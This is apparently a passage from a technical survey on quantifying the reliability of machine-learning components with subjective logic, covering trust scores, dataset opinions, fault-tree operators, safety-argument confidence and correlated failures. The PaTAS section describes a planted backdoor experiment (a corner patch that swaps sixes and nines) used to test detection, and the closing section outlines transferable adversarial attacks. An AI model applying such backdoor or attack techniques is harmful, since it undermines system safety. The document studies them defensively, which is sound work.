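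One test of the method used temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the network's raw outputs by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. On CIFAR-10, trust in the uncorrected network fell to about 0.48 during training, while trust in the corrected one settled at about 0.70. Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest probability, so both versions give the same answers and fail equally often. Since their trust scores differ anyway, the score cannot be measuring the failure rate.

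Two very different networks can get the same evidence counts on a test set of 10,000 images, with 1,000 in each of ten classes. The first network is always right and always certain. For each class, it gives 1,000 images a probability of 1, in a bin centred on 0.95, and 9,000 images a probability of 0, in a bin centred on 0.05. The positive evidence is 1,000, and the negative evidence is 50 + 450 = 500. The second network ignores the image and gives every class a probability of exactly 0.1. For each class, all 10,000 images fall in the bin centred on 0.15, so the positive evidence is again 1,000 and the negative evidence is 1,500 − 1,000 = 500.

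Both networks get a trust of 0.67, although one never fails and the other fails 90% of the time. Ouattara and colleagues report a similar trust, 0.65, for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so much of the distrust in that network probably comes from using the middle of each bin. Using the average probability in each bin instead would remove this error, but both networks would then have a trust close to 1, because both are calibrated and calibration does not measure accuracy.

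### PaTAS

*PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025), another framework from the same group, tracks trust through the inside of a network. It builds a parallel copy of the network and attaches an opinion to every number in it about whether reliable evidence supports that number. The copy never changes the network's answers.

Engineers supply opinions about the input features, such as pixels, and about the training labels. Each weight in the network starts with a vacuous opinion. An ordinary neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. The corresponding trust calculation discounts each input's opinion by the opinion about the weight, then combines the results by averaging fusion. It doesn't use the size of the weight, so an input that barely changes the network's output affects the trust as much as one that determines the output.

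During training, PaTAS updates the opinions about the weights after each batch of examples:

1. For each neuron, it looks at the gradients of the incoming weights. A gradient smaller than a threshold ε counts as positive evidence and a larger one as negative. With W = 2, the counts give an opinion about the neuron.
2. It weakens this opinion according to the trust in the batch's labels and uses the result to revise the opinion about each incoming weight.
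3. It adjusts the weight's opinion again using a cautious combination of the opinions about the input and the labels, which takes the lower belief and the higher disbelief of the two.

The idea is that if a weight still needs large corrections late in training, trusted data does not support its value. Ouattara and colleagues acknowledge that gradient size is an imperfect sign of this, since it also depends on the learning rate and random variation between batches. PaTAS assesses a single answer by following only the neurons that were active for its input.

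The paper states that the output is not a probability of correctness, and its experiments confirm this. On a medical dataset of 569 breast tumour samples, a network trained on clean data had a test accuracy of 97%. Its trust was 0.88 with the threshold ε set to 0.1, and 0.62 with ε = 0.01. Another network, trained with noisy labels that the engineers had marked as uncertain, was 94% accurate but had a trust of only 0.29 with ε = 0.1.

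Another experiment used MNIST with a share of the labels flipped before training. The last column of the table shows the failure rate implied by the network's average confidence.

| Labels flipped | Observed failure rate | Trust | Failure rate implied by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | 0.998 | 1.9% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 0.682 | 15.9% |
| 30% | 6.3% | 0.682 | 31.6% |
| 50% | 17.2% | 0.681 | 52.4% |

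Trust falls sharply when any training labels are wrong, then stays the same while the failure rate triples. It can therefore detect corrupted training data without test data, but it does not estimate the failure rate. Ouattara and colleagues could make trust fall gradually, from 0.951 to 0.805, by giving PaTAS the true share of flipped labels, which engineers seldom know. Average confidence predicts the failure rate well for the cleanly trained network. With flipped labels, the failure rate it predicts is up to five times too high, probably because the network's confidence also reflects the chance that a label is wrong.

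In a third experiment, Ouattara and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding a small patch to the corner of one third of the training images and swapping the labels of the sixes and nines among them. The trained network classified 98.0% of clean threes correctly, with a trust of 0.884, and 97.6% of clean sixes, with a trust of 0.503. The lower trust for sixes is a useful warning, because accuracy on clean images does not show the problem. But sixes with the patch also had a trust of 0.503, though the network misclassified 99% of them.

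PaTAS can distinguish the patched images from clean ones if it also receives suitable opinions about the inputs. In a later test, Ouattara and colleagues based these opinions on how well each pixel matched the training data, and the input opinions alone separated the two groups perfectly.

The comparison of PaTAS with other methods used the same input opinions and measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen problem case a worse score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The networks were trained on handwritten digits, and the problem cases were pictures of clothing or corrupted digits.

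| Method | Clothing among digits | Corrupted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Input opinions alone | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PaTAS with input opinions | 0.975 | 0.972 |
| Softmax probability | 0.883 | 0.631 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.883 | 0.547 |

Ouattara and colleagues report that passing trust through the network made detection slightly worse than using the input opinions alone. Evidential deep learning did no better than softmax here, unlike in the original experiments. When digits were the unfamiliar inputs instead, the input opinions scored 0.481, worse than guessing, and PaTAS scored 0.781, slightly below softmax at 0.805.

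The most relevant comparison for reliability is how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones. On clean digits, PaTAS and softmax both reached an AUROC of 0.979. On corrupted digits, PaTAS fell to 0.895, while softmax scored 0.974. The corruption hardly reduced the network's accuracy, so the network was still right on most of the unusual inputs that PaTAS flagged.

### Opinions about the training set

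Engineers can also form an opinion about the training data before they have a network to test. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of AI Training Dataset using Subjective Logic*, assess the claim that a dataset is unbiased. They measure only one aspect of bias, the balance between classes, in more than 50,000 images of 43 kinds of German traffic sign.

In a balanced collection, each kind would make up 1/43, or 2.3%, of the images. The method counts the share of kinds within 2 percentage points of this figure as positive evidence and the rest as negative. This range is wide: a kind with 4.3% of the images and one with 0.33% both count as balanced. Uncertainty depends on how the number of images compares with a theoretical estimate of the number the network needs, not on these counts.

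Adding artificial images of rare signs raised belief from 0.50 to 0.64 and reduced disbelief from 0.11 to 0. The accuracy of a network trained on the data hardly changed, from 95.17% to 95.10%. Accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points on warning signs and 1.7 points on other signs, but these gains are hard to reconcile with the slight fall in overall accuracy.

In a second test, Ouattara and colleagues used data from 100 imaginary manufacturers and removed all warning signs from more and more of their contributions. Accuracy on warning signs fell from 82% to 0%, and on other signs from 92% to 76%. Belief fell too, slowly at first and then sharply once about 60 contributions had no warning signs. In a second version of the method, which counts each contribution as one success or failure depending on its balance, belief fell linearly.

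This shows that belief responds to a severe imbalance that also harms the network. It does not show how to convert belief into a failure rate, and the first test shows that belief can rise considerably while the failure rate stays the same. Balance may also be the wrong goal, because some imbalances, as Ouattara and colleagues point out, reflect how often things occur in the real world. To use such an opinion to set a prior for a component's reliability, an assessor would need records of earlier datasets and the failure rates of the networks trained on them.

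### When annotators disagree

The labels in the training data may be wrong. *Quantifying Dataset Trustworthiness from Labeling Bias Using Subjective Logic* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues) treats each person's label for an image as one observation. If 46 of 50 people agree with the chosen label and 4 disagree, the usual formulas with W = 2 give a belief of 0.885, a disbelief of 0.077 and an uncertainty of 0.038.

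They tested this on CIFAR-10H, which contains about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 photographs, and compared trust with the share of people who disagreed with the majority. The correlation was −1.00, whether they used 5, 10, 20 or 50 labels for each image. The formula guarantees this result, so it is no evidence that the method works. With a fixed number n of labels, trust is n/(n + 2) times the share who agree with the majority, so it falls in a straight line as disagreement rises. Average trust rose from 0.69 with 5 labels to 0.92 with 50, again largely because of the formula, which gives only 0.71 when all 5 labels agree.

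The experiments do not test whether networks fail more often on images with low trust. They plausibly do, since images that confuse people may also be hard for networks. The opinion also depends on the assumption that the annotators are independent, although poor lighting or unclear instructions can mislead all of them at once.

Ouattara and colleagues suggest sending doubtful images back for more labels, which would also make the failure counts that every other estimate relies on more accurate. Suppose annotators overlook 5 of every 1,000 pedestrians in the test recordings, and the detector misses 8, including those 5. The test doesn't count the 5 as pedestrians, so the detector appears to miss 3 of 995, and its measured failure probability is 0.3% instead of 0.8%.

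## From component estimates to an estimate for the system

The engineers now have opinions about the camera detector, the lidar detector and the planner, but they want to know how often the vehicle will fail to stop for a pedestrian. The vehicle stops if at least one detector reports the pedestrian and the planner then orders a stop. Subjective logic has one operator for "at least one must work" and another for "all must work", so the engineers can combine their opinions from the bottom of the fault tree to the top.

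### Multiplication and co-multiplication

Jøsang and McAnally (2005), in *Multiplication and comultiplication of beliefs*, described both operators. Multiplication takes opinions about two independent components, (b₁, d₁, u₁, a₁) and (b₂, d₂, u₂, a₂), and returns an opinion that both work:

b = b₁·b₂ + [(1 − a₁)·a₂·b₁·u₂ + a₁·(1 − a₂)·u₁·b₂]/(1 − a₁·a₂)

d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁·d₂

u = u₁·u₂ + [(1 − a₂)·b₁·u₂ + (1 − a₁)·u₁·b₂]/(1 − a₁·a₂)

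a = a₁·a₂

The fractions divide up the cases in which the evidence supports one component and leaves the other uncertain, so that the expected probability of the result exactly equals the product of the two components' expected probabilities.

Co-multiplication is the mirror image, with belief and disbelief exchanged, and gives an opinion that at least one of the two works:

b = b₁ + b₂ − b₁·b₂

d = d₁·d₂ + [a₁·(1 − a₂)·d₁·u₂ + (1 − a₁)·a₂·u₁·d₂]/(a₁ + a₂ − a₁·a₂)

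u = u₁·u₂ + [a₂·d₁·u₂ + a₁·u₁·d₂]/(a₁ + a₂ − a₁·a₂)

a = a₁ + a₂ − a₁·a₂

For the vehicle, the engineers co-multiply the opinions about the detectors, then multiply the result by the opinion about the planner.

| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Base rate | Expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one detector reports the pedestrian | 0.999960 | 0.000007 | 0.000033 | 0.75 | 0.0015% |
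| The planner orders a stop | 0.9960 | 0 | 0.0040 | 0.5 | 0.20% |
| The vehicle stops | 0.9968 | 0.000007 | 0.0032 | 0.375 | 0.20% |

If the two detectors fail independently, both miss the pedestrian about 1.5 times in 100,000 encounters. The planner therefore accounts for more than 99% of the vehicle's expected failures, although it never failed in testing. Its estimated failure probability of 0.20% is 1/502, and the 1 in the numerator comes from the prior. If the engineers raised the planner's base rate from 0.5 to 0.99, the estimate for the whole vehicle would fall from 0.20% to 0.0055% with no change in the evidence.

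On these figures, more detector tests would waste money, since even perfect detectors would leave the vehicle's failure probability at 0.20%. Another 500 planner tests without a failure would halve it. But this advice depends on the tiny figure for the detectors, which is suspect. Its uncertainty of 0.000033 corresponds to about 60,000 encounters, but the engineers ran only 1,000 with one detector and 200 with the other. The rest of the apparent precision comes from assuming that the detectors miss independently. To show directly, at 95% confidence, that joint misses are this rare, the engineers would need about 200,000 encounters with both detectors running and no joint miss.

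The word "independent" also has two meanings here. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) calls two opinions independent if the evidence behind them does not overlap. The opinions about the vehicle's detectors are independent in this sense because the engineers ran separate trials. But multiplying the detectors' failure probabilities also requires the failures to be independent, meaning that a miss by one detector does not make a miss by the other more likely.

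### Each component may appear only once

In ordinary logic, "(camera or lidar) and planner" means the same as "(camera and planner) or (lidar and planner)". In subjective logic, the first expression gives the vehicle a failure probability of 0.20% and the second gives 0.0035%, which is 58 times lower.

The second expression contains the planner twice, and the operators treat the two appearances as separate planners that fail independently. This makes the vehicle appear much safer than it is, because it has only one planner. Ordinary probabilities lead to the same mistake if an analyst multiplies them without noticing the repetition.

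Majority votes also have this problem. If the operators describe the 2-out-of-3 service as "models 1 and 2, or models 1 and 3, or models 2 and 3", each model appears twice. With an error rate of 10% for each model, treating these repeated appearances as independent would put the vote's failure probability at 0.7%, when the correct figure for independent models is 2.8%. Engineers should use the k-out-of-n formula instead.

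### How good the approximation is

The operators give the correct expected probability, but not the correct spread. If the success probabilities of two components each have a Beta distribution, their product generally does not. For example, if nobody has tested either component, both distributions are uniform, and the probability p that both work has the density −ln(p), which is not a Beta density. The multiplication operator returns the Beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 1.5. Its mean of 0.25 is correct, but its standard deviation is 0.25 instead of 0.22. It also gives a 13% chance that p is below 0.01, when the true chance is 5.6%.

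Moment matching is one alternative. For independent quantities, the mean of a product is the product of the means, and the same holds for the averages of the squares. The analyst calculates both for the system and picks the Beta distribution that has them. If m is the mean and v the average of the square, the two parameters of that distribution add up to

S = (m − v)/(v − m²)

Sampling is even simpler. A computer draws a failure probability for each component from its Beta distribution, calculates the system's failure probability from the three numbers, and repeats this 100,000 times. The results approximate the distribution of the system's failure probability, whatever its shape. Sampling also correctly handles a component that appears twice in the formula, because the computer uses the same drawn value in both places.

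| Method | Mean failure probability of the vehicle | Standard deviation | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective logic operators | 0.201% | 0.179% | 0.56% |
| Moment matching | 0.201% | 0.199% | 0.60% |
| Sampling | 0.201% | 0.199% | 0.60% |

The operators make the distribution too narrow here, though they made it too wide for the untested pair. The same error appears in another form in the earlier table, where the vehicle's uncertainty (0.0032) is lower than the planner's (0.0040). Nearly all the doubt about the vehicle comes from doubt about the planner, so the engineers can't know more about the vehicle than about the planner.

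An error of 10% in the standard deviation is small compared with the effect of the base rate. Zennaro, Ivanovska and Jøsang (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators*, observed that people could easily work out how fast the operators are but had no estimates of the operators' bias. They propose measuring the bias for each use by running the operator, simulating the same calculation by sampling, and measuring the distance between the two distributions. They apply this method to multiplication and fusion, and also compare the operators with moment matching.

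Larger models need approximations at every step. Kaplan and colleagues describe a subjective Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each conditional probability has a Beta distribution. The method passes messages between neighbouring variables and approximates each message by a Beta distribution, using moment matching and a first-order Taylor expansion. In simulations, the confidence ranges contained the true probabilities about as often as they should. The method covers yes-or-no variables in networks without loops.

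When engineers assess a system at their desks, sampling takes seconds and needs no such restrictions. The operators are more useful in a moving car, which may have to update hundreds of opinions several times a second.

### Conclusions from uncertain premises

Multiplication assumes that the vehicle certainly fails if no detector reports the pedestrian. In reality a human driver might brake. Deduction, a third operator, handles such cases. It draws a conclusion y from an uncertain premise x, using one opinion about y for the case that x is true and another for the case that x is false. The expected probability follows the ordinary rule:

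P(y) = P(x)·P(y if x) + (1 − P(x))·P(y if not x)

The full opinion about y is a weighted average of three opinions: one for a true premise, one for a false premise, and one for when nothing is known about the premise. Their weights are the premise's belief, disbelief and uncertainty, respectively. The third opinion's expected probability comes from the premise's base rate, and its uncertainty is as high as the other two opinions allow.

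Let x be "at least one detector reports the pedestrian" and y be "the vehicle stops". If the vehicle never stops without a report, deduction gives the same expected failure probability as multiplication. If a driver brakes in time in half of the encounters without a report, joint misses cause 0.74 failures per 100,000 encounters instead of 1.5.

That "half" is hard to support with evidence because it concerns what happens after both detectors have missed someone, which the engineers have never seen. They could stage this on a test track with the detectors switched off, but a driver who knows about the experiment will pay more attention than usual.

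### When only the system's failure is visible

Sometimes engineers observe only a failure of the whole system. The vehicle fails to stop, nobody knows why, and they must decide which component's failure count to increase. They can never work out each component's reliability from such reports alone. For example, five unexplained failures in 1,000 encounters are equally compatible with a bad planner and good detectors, or a good planner and bad detectors.

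After one unexplained failure, Bayes' rule can still use the earlier estimates to infer the probable cause. It gives a 99.3% probability that the planner was responsible and 0.7% that the detectors were. The planner's expected failure probability then doubles to 0.40%. But the planner's share is so high mainly because of its prior. With a base rate of 0.99 instead of 0.5, its share would be 73%. The failure would then raise the estimated failure probabilities of all three components, and the engineers would still not know what went wrong. A log that records whether either detector reported the pedestrian would show whether the planner or the detectors failed.

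The evidence about a single component is often indirect too. Kaplan, Şensoy and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Observable Update for Subjective Logic and Its Application for Trust Estimation*, give the example of police who want to know in which districts criminals live. The police know where each crime took place but may never find the culprit. They can only say, for each district, how likely a crime in that place would be if the culprit lived there.

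A partial observation of this kind produces a mixture of distributions, one for each outcome that may have occurred. The 2015 paper uses moment matching to replace the mixture with a single Dirichlet distribution, so the result is again an opinion. Earlier work handled one partial observation at a time, and the paper extends it to handle several at once.

Suppose the lidar has another encounter, and the recording is unclear but four times as likely if the lidar missed the pedestrian as if it detected the pedestrian. Before the recording, the odds of a miss were 1 to 201, so afterwards they are 4 to 201, and the chance of a miss is 2%. The expected failure probability is still 0.50%. Adding 0.8 of a failure and 0.2 of a success would wrongly raise it to 0.89%, because that ignores how rarely the lidar fails. Moment matching gives parameters that add up to 199, compared with 202 before, so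 this unclear recording slightly reduces the amount of evidence.

Systems of cooperating language-model agents usually keep a complete log, but it is hard to tell from the log what caused a failure. One agent may make an early mistake that others repeat for dozens of steps. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 such systems, and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The best automated methods identified the agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Newer models may well do better, but counts from an attribution method are of little use until someone has measured its accuracy on the system in question.

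Suppose three agents cause 60, 30 and 10 of 100 failures, and an attribution method names the right agent 53.5% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random.

| Agent | True number of failures | Expected number after attribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 41 |
| B | 30 | 32 |
| C | 10 | 26 |

The method makes the agents look much more alike than they are, and agent C appears to fail more than twice as often as it does. Engineers who know the method's error rates can correct the counts, in this case by subtracting 23.25 from each and dividing by 0.3025. But the division makes random variation in the counts about three times as large, so they need to observe many more failures to get the same precision. If the method's mistakes follow a pattern, such as always attributing failures to the last agent, the engineers have to measure that pattern before they can correct for it.

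### Judging a whole car while it drives

An automated car also needs a way to check whether its components are currently working. Many research groups have built monitors for single components, such as localization or planning, but combining the monitors' outputs is difficult. Orf, Ochs and colleagues (2025), in *Functionality Assessment Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems using Subjective Networks*, point out that simple logic, in which one faulty component makes the whole system faulty, discards most of the information from the monitors. It also ignores the possibility that a monitor is wrong.

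Their framework turns the car's software into a graph. Each component is a node, and an edge runs from one component to another if the second uses data from the first. A planner, for example, depends on the map and on localization. Monitors have nodes of their own. The calculation combines operators that this and earlier sections have described:

1. Trust discounting adjusts each monitor's opinion.
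2. Cumulative fusion combines the opinions of all monitors that watch the same component.
3. Deduction carries the opinions along the data flow, so that doubt about localization becomes doubt about the planner.

Because the graph has the same structure as the software, engineers can trace a low overall rating back to the part that caused it. To show that the framework is feasible, Orf and colleagues applied it to recordings from their own vehicle.

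Cumulative fusion hides conflict between monitors, just as it does between bench and road tests. If one monitor gives localization a belief of 0.8 and a disbelief of 0.1, and another gives the reverse, the fused uncertainty is only 0.05. The fused estimate would be that localization works half the time, when a broken monitor is the more likely explanation for the disagreement.

Deduction also needs an opinion for every combination of working and faulty inputs. A planner with two inputs needs four opinions, and one with ten inputs needs 1,024. The edges in the basic graph follow the data, so the graph leaves out causes of failure that components share without exchanging data, such as a failing power supply. Orf and colleagues allow engineers to add other kinds of dependency, but the engineers have to identify them first.

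### Opinions in safety arguments

Before a car goes on sale, its maker usually has to present an assurance argument, a structured explanation of why people should believe the car is safe. The top claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence such as test results. Several researchers attach opinions to the claims and calculate the resulting confidence in the top claim.

*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) starts with the evidence for a single component. Suppose a network classifies pedestrians with 99% accuracy in a test. How far that figure can be trusted depends on the quality of the test data, which in turn depends on how well the developers understand the situations the car will meet. Herd and Burton form an opinion about each of these layers and use trust discounting to carry doubt from one to the next. They apply this method to the recall of a traffic-sign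 classifier and conclude that single figures for common metrics tend to overestimate performance.

This conclusion is plausible, but discounting makes it hard to reach any other. Suppose a classifier gives 990 correct answers in 1,000, and the data and the task description each have a trust of 0.9. With a base rate of 0.5, the discounted opinion has an expected accuracy of 90% instead of 99%. Discounting would move any other metric toward 50% in the same way. The method lets engineers record doubts about their data, but the size of the correction depends on the trust values. They would have to test the classifier on better data to find out whether 90% is closer to the truth than 99%.

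Herd and colleagues extend the calculation to the whole argument. If a claim needs all of its subclaims, they multiply the opinions on those subclaims, and if any one subclaim is enough, they co-multiply them. They fuse opinions from separate pieces of evidence for the same claim. They treat each step from premise to conclusion as a deduction, with an explicit opinion about whether the step is justified. They also assign opinions to assumptions, so a reader can see how the opinion on the top claim changes when an assumption becomes doubtful.

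In the worked example, every step has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 if its premise holds. If the premise fails, the conclusion fails too.

| Evidence at the bottom | Belief in the top claim | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed quality | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Certain | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |

Even certain evidence gives a belief of only 0.86, because doubt about the steps accumulates on the way up the argument. This is sensible, because good tests can't make up for a bad argument. But it means that the result depends largely on the 0.95, which Herd and colleagues chose for illustration. That figure is equivalent to having seen such a step prove sound 38 times and never fail, and few engineers have records like that.

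The result also depends on where the argument includes reasoning steps. If two alternative safeguards each support a claim with a belief of 0.95, co-multiplication gives a combined belief of 0.9975. An earlier scheme by Yuan and colleagues would use that as the final value. Herd and colleagues add a final step for the reasoning that connects the alternatives to the claim, which reduces the belief to 0.948. This leaves about 20 times as much doubt, although both are reasonable ways to draw the same argument.

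### Updating an argument on the road

Confidence can change once the car is in use. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, link claims in the argument to safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim still seems to hold. Their example is a traffic cone detector in a simulator. A frame violates the indicator if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Every ten frames, the method converts the counts of good and bad frames into an opinion.

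Cumulative fusion first adds this opinion to the existing one. Another operator, the refuting challenger, then moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations. Herd and Heinemann say that this is not Bayesian updating. They want good frames to build confidence slowly and any violation to reduce it at once.

The detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in design-time tests, which gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance. If the next ten frames contain one violation, disbelief in the indicator is 1/12, and that share of the belief in the claim moves to disbelief. Belief in the claim then drops to 0.876, whereas simply adding the new counts to the old ones would have left it at 0.956. In effect, one bad frame turns about 195 past successes into failures, and belief would take about 440 clean windows to return to its old value. It recovers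 faster in the experiment because Herd and Heinemann first add uncertainty to the test result.

If one frame in ten kept violating the indicator, belief would fall towards zero, even though the detector would be working in the other nine. That behaviour is reasonable for an alarm that prompts a fleet operator to investigate. But the belief no longer estimates how often the detector works, so engineers should not multiply it by the estimates for other components.

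The starting value has a different problem. The belief that the detector performs well enough is set to 0.956, which is the share of cones it found. But the tests make it practically certain that the detector would meet a requirement of 90% recall and practically certain that it would miss one of 99%. An argument about requirements should use the confidence that a requirement holds, not a failure rate. For the planner, this confidence can be calculated from the test results. With a uniform prior, 500 demands without a failure give 99.3% confidence that its failure probability is below 1%.

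### Is a number for confidence worth having?

The best-known case against such calculations is a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016). According to slides by Rushby (2017), it examined 12 proposals. Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. A proposal's supporters usually presented one example with a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past projects. Graydon and Holloway also constructed counterexamples, and other researchers draw from their work the objection that the meaning of the numbers is often unclear.

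The newer work has not met this challenge, because neither paper tests whether using the numbers improves engineers' decisions. The assurance argument with the 0.95 steps is an illustrative example, and the cone detector ran in a simulator.

In one reply, Rushby points out that standards already accept less assurance where less is at stake. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for its Level D. Anyone who defends this difference needs some idea of how much confidence the 45 omitted objectives would have added. That is a good reason to want a numerical estimate of confidence, but it does not support any particular way of calculating one.

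Another reply is to use simpler mathematics. If an argument needs four claims and an assessor is 95% confident in each, the chance that all four hold is at least 80%, however the doubts are related. Independence would raise this only to 81%. Dependence matters more when the argument needs only one of two alternative claims to hold. If the assessor is 95% confident in each, the chance that both are false is 0.25% if they are independent, but it can be as high as 5% if they are not. An assessor can therefore combine necessary claims with little risk and should ask for independence to be justified only where the argument relies on alternatives. The developers of a method built on such bounds say it avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples.

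Herd and colleagues defend the calculation mostly as a way to find weak links and to see how new evidence changes an argument. The numbers need not be exact for this purpose, as long as reasonable changes in the inputs don't alter the ranking of the weak links. Herd and colleagues concede that the independence their operators assume often fails in practice, for example when several metrics come from the same dataset. They also concede that few practitioners use such methods, mainly because of the effort and the lack of guidance.

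The objection is weaker for estimates built from failure counts, because engineers can check their predictions against observed failures. If the vehicle's failure probability is 0.20%, 10,000 encounters with the complete vehicle should produce about 20 failures, and even 1,500 encounters without a failure would cast doubt on the estimate. Engineers can't test a belief of 0.86 in a single safety argument this way. They would need a record of many arguments, with the confidence stated for each claim and whether the claim turned out to be true.

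## Why components fail together, and how often they do

The estimate for the vehicle assumed that the camera and lidar detectors miss pedestrians independently. But even if two companies developed the detectors independently and used different training data, both detectors may miss the same pedestrians.

### Inputs that are hard for every program

The explanation comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write programs for the same specification and the system uses the output most of them agree on. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) consider the population of all programs such teams might write. They define θ(x) as the share of these programs that fail on input x, so it measures how difficult x is for the population. For a learned component, the population would be all the networks that different teams might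 train for the same task.

If someone picks two programs at random, each fails on a given input with probability θ(x), and on that input their failures are independent. Both therefore fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the operational profile gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where p, the average of θ, is the failure probability of a random program. Independence would give only p². The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee think unlikely in most applications.

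Suppose 99% of inputs are easy and 1% are hard, and the probability θ that a random program fails is 0.001 on an easy input and 0.5 on a hard one. A random program then fails on about 0.6% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0036% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.25%, about 70 times as often, and their error correlation is 0.41. When one program fails, there is an 83% chance that the input was hard, and on hard inputs the other program fails half the time.

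Voting among three such programs barely helps. The vote fails on 0.50% of inputs, compared with 0.60% for a single program and 0.011% if failures were independent. Adding more programs would not improve this, because on the hard inputs a majority is wrong half the time however many programs vote. If θ is above one half, adding programs makes the vote fail more often on those inputs. On inputs where 60% of programs fail, a vote of three fails 65% of the time, and a very large vote fails almost every time.

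Eckhardt and Lee's main example is milder. On about 99% of inputs, no program fails, and on the rest θ is between 1% and 10%. Going from one program to five reduces the failure probability about a hundredfold, but the independence formula predicts a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. To get below one failure in a billion, the system needs 17 programs instead of the five that the formula predicts.

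These results are averages over the population, so two particular programs may fail on completely different inputs. The model gives the expected joint failure rate for a pair before anyone has tested it.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which testing makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. If testing removed every failure on the easy inputs in the example above, each program's failure probability would fall from 0.60% to 0.50%. The probability of joint failure would stay at 0.25%, which would then be 100 times the rate expected if the programs failed independently.

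### When the components work differently

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They let the programs come from populations that use different methods, and showed that this reduces the probability of joint failure. With two populations, an input has two difficulties, θ₁ and θ₂, and the same reasoning as before gives

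P(both fail) = p₁·p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance, unlike a variance, can be zero or negative, which is the theoretical reason for combining a camera with a lidar instead of using two cameras. In the next table, each detector has a difficulty of 0.5 on 1% of encounters and 0.001 on the rest, as before, but the overlap between their hard encounters varies.

| Share of one detector's hard encounters that are also hard for the other | Joint misses per million encounters | Compared with independence |
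|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,501 | 70 times |
| 50% | 1,256 | 35 times |
| 10% | 260 | 7 times |
| 1% | 36 | equal |
| 0% | 11 | 0.3 times |

The independence assumption therefore holds here only if the camera's hard encounters are no harder than average for the lidar. An overlap of one in ten produces seven times as many joint misses as independence would. Fog could easily cause that much overlap because it affects both detectors, whereas darkness mainly affects the camera.

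### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

In the best-known test of the independence assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone from the same specification. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a program that had already gone through several million tests.

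Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced about 127 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Pairs of programs varied a great deal in how often they failed together. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, about two joint failures would be expected, but there were 325, which makes the error correlation 0.22. Another California program failed only 97 times, but the same Virginia program also failed on 94 of those cases. Some other pairs never failed together.

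About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, for example, several students looked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. One program failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, always on cases where the first also failed. Programs that share a fault do not always fail together, however. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when rounding matters. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but two or more of them failed on the same case only eight times.

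Knight and Leveson limit their result to one application and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and they do not claim that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the attacks misdescribed it. As a single counterexample, the experiment is enough to show that separate development does not guarantee independent failures, but it cannot show how strong the dependence will be in other applications.

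Writing several versions of a program used to be too expensive for most projects, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the technique because language models write programs so cheaply. Programs written by one language model lack the separate authors that Knight and Leveson's 27 programs had, so anyone who votes among a model's programs should first count how often they fail together.

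### What AI components have in common

Learned components can share causes of failure that independently written programs do not:

- **Training data.** Two networks that learn from the same images have the same gaps, such as too few people in wheelchairs.
- **Label errors.** If annotators consistently overlook people behind parked cars, every network trained on their labels learns to overlook them too.
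- **Pretrained parts.** Developers often adapt an existing network instead of training a new one, so separate products can inherit the same weaknesses.
- **Sensors and surroundings.** A dirty lens gives every network that reads the camera the same bad image. Different sensors may still share the weather, the power supply or a clock.
- **Attackers.** Someone may deliberately look for inputs that mislead several models at once.

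An attacker can mislead the models in a system without access to them by training a similar model, finding a small change to an input that misleads it, and sending the changed input to the real system. This can work because such attacks often transfer, meaning they also mislead other models trained for the same task.

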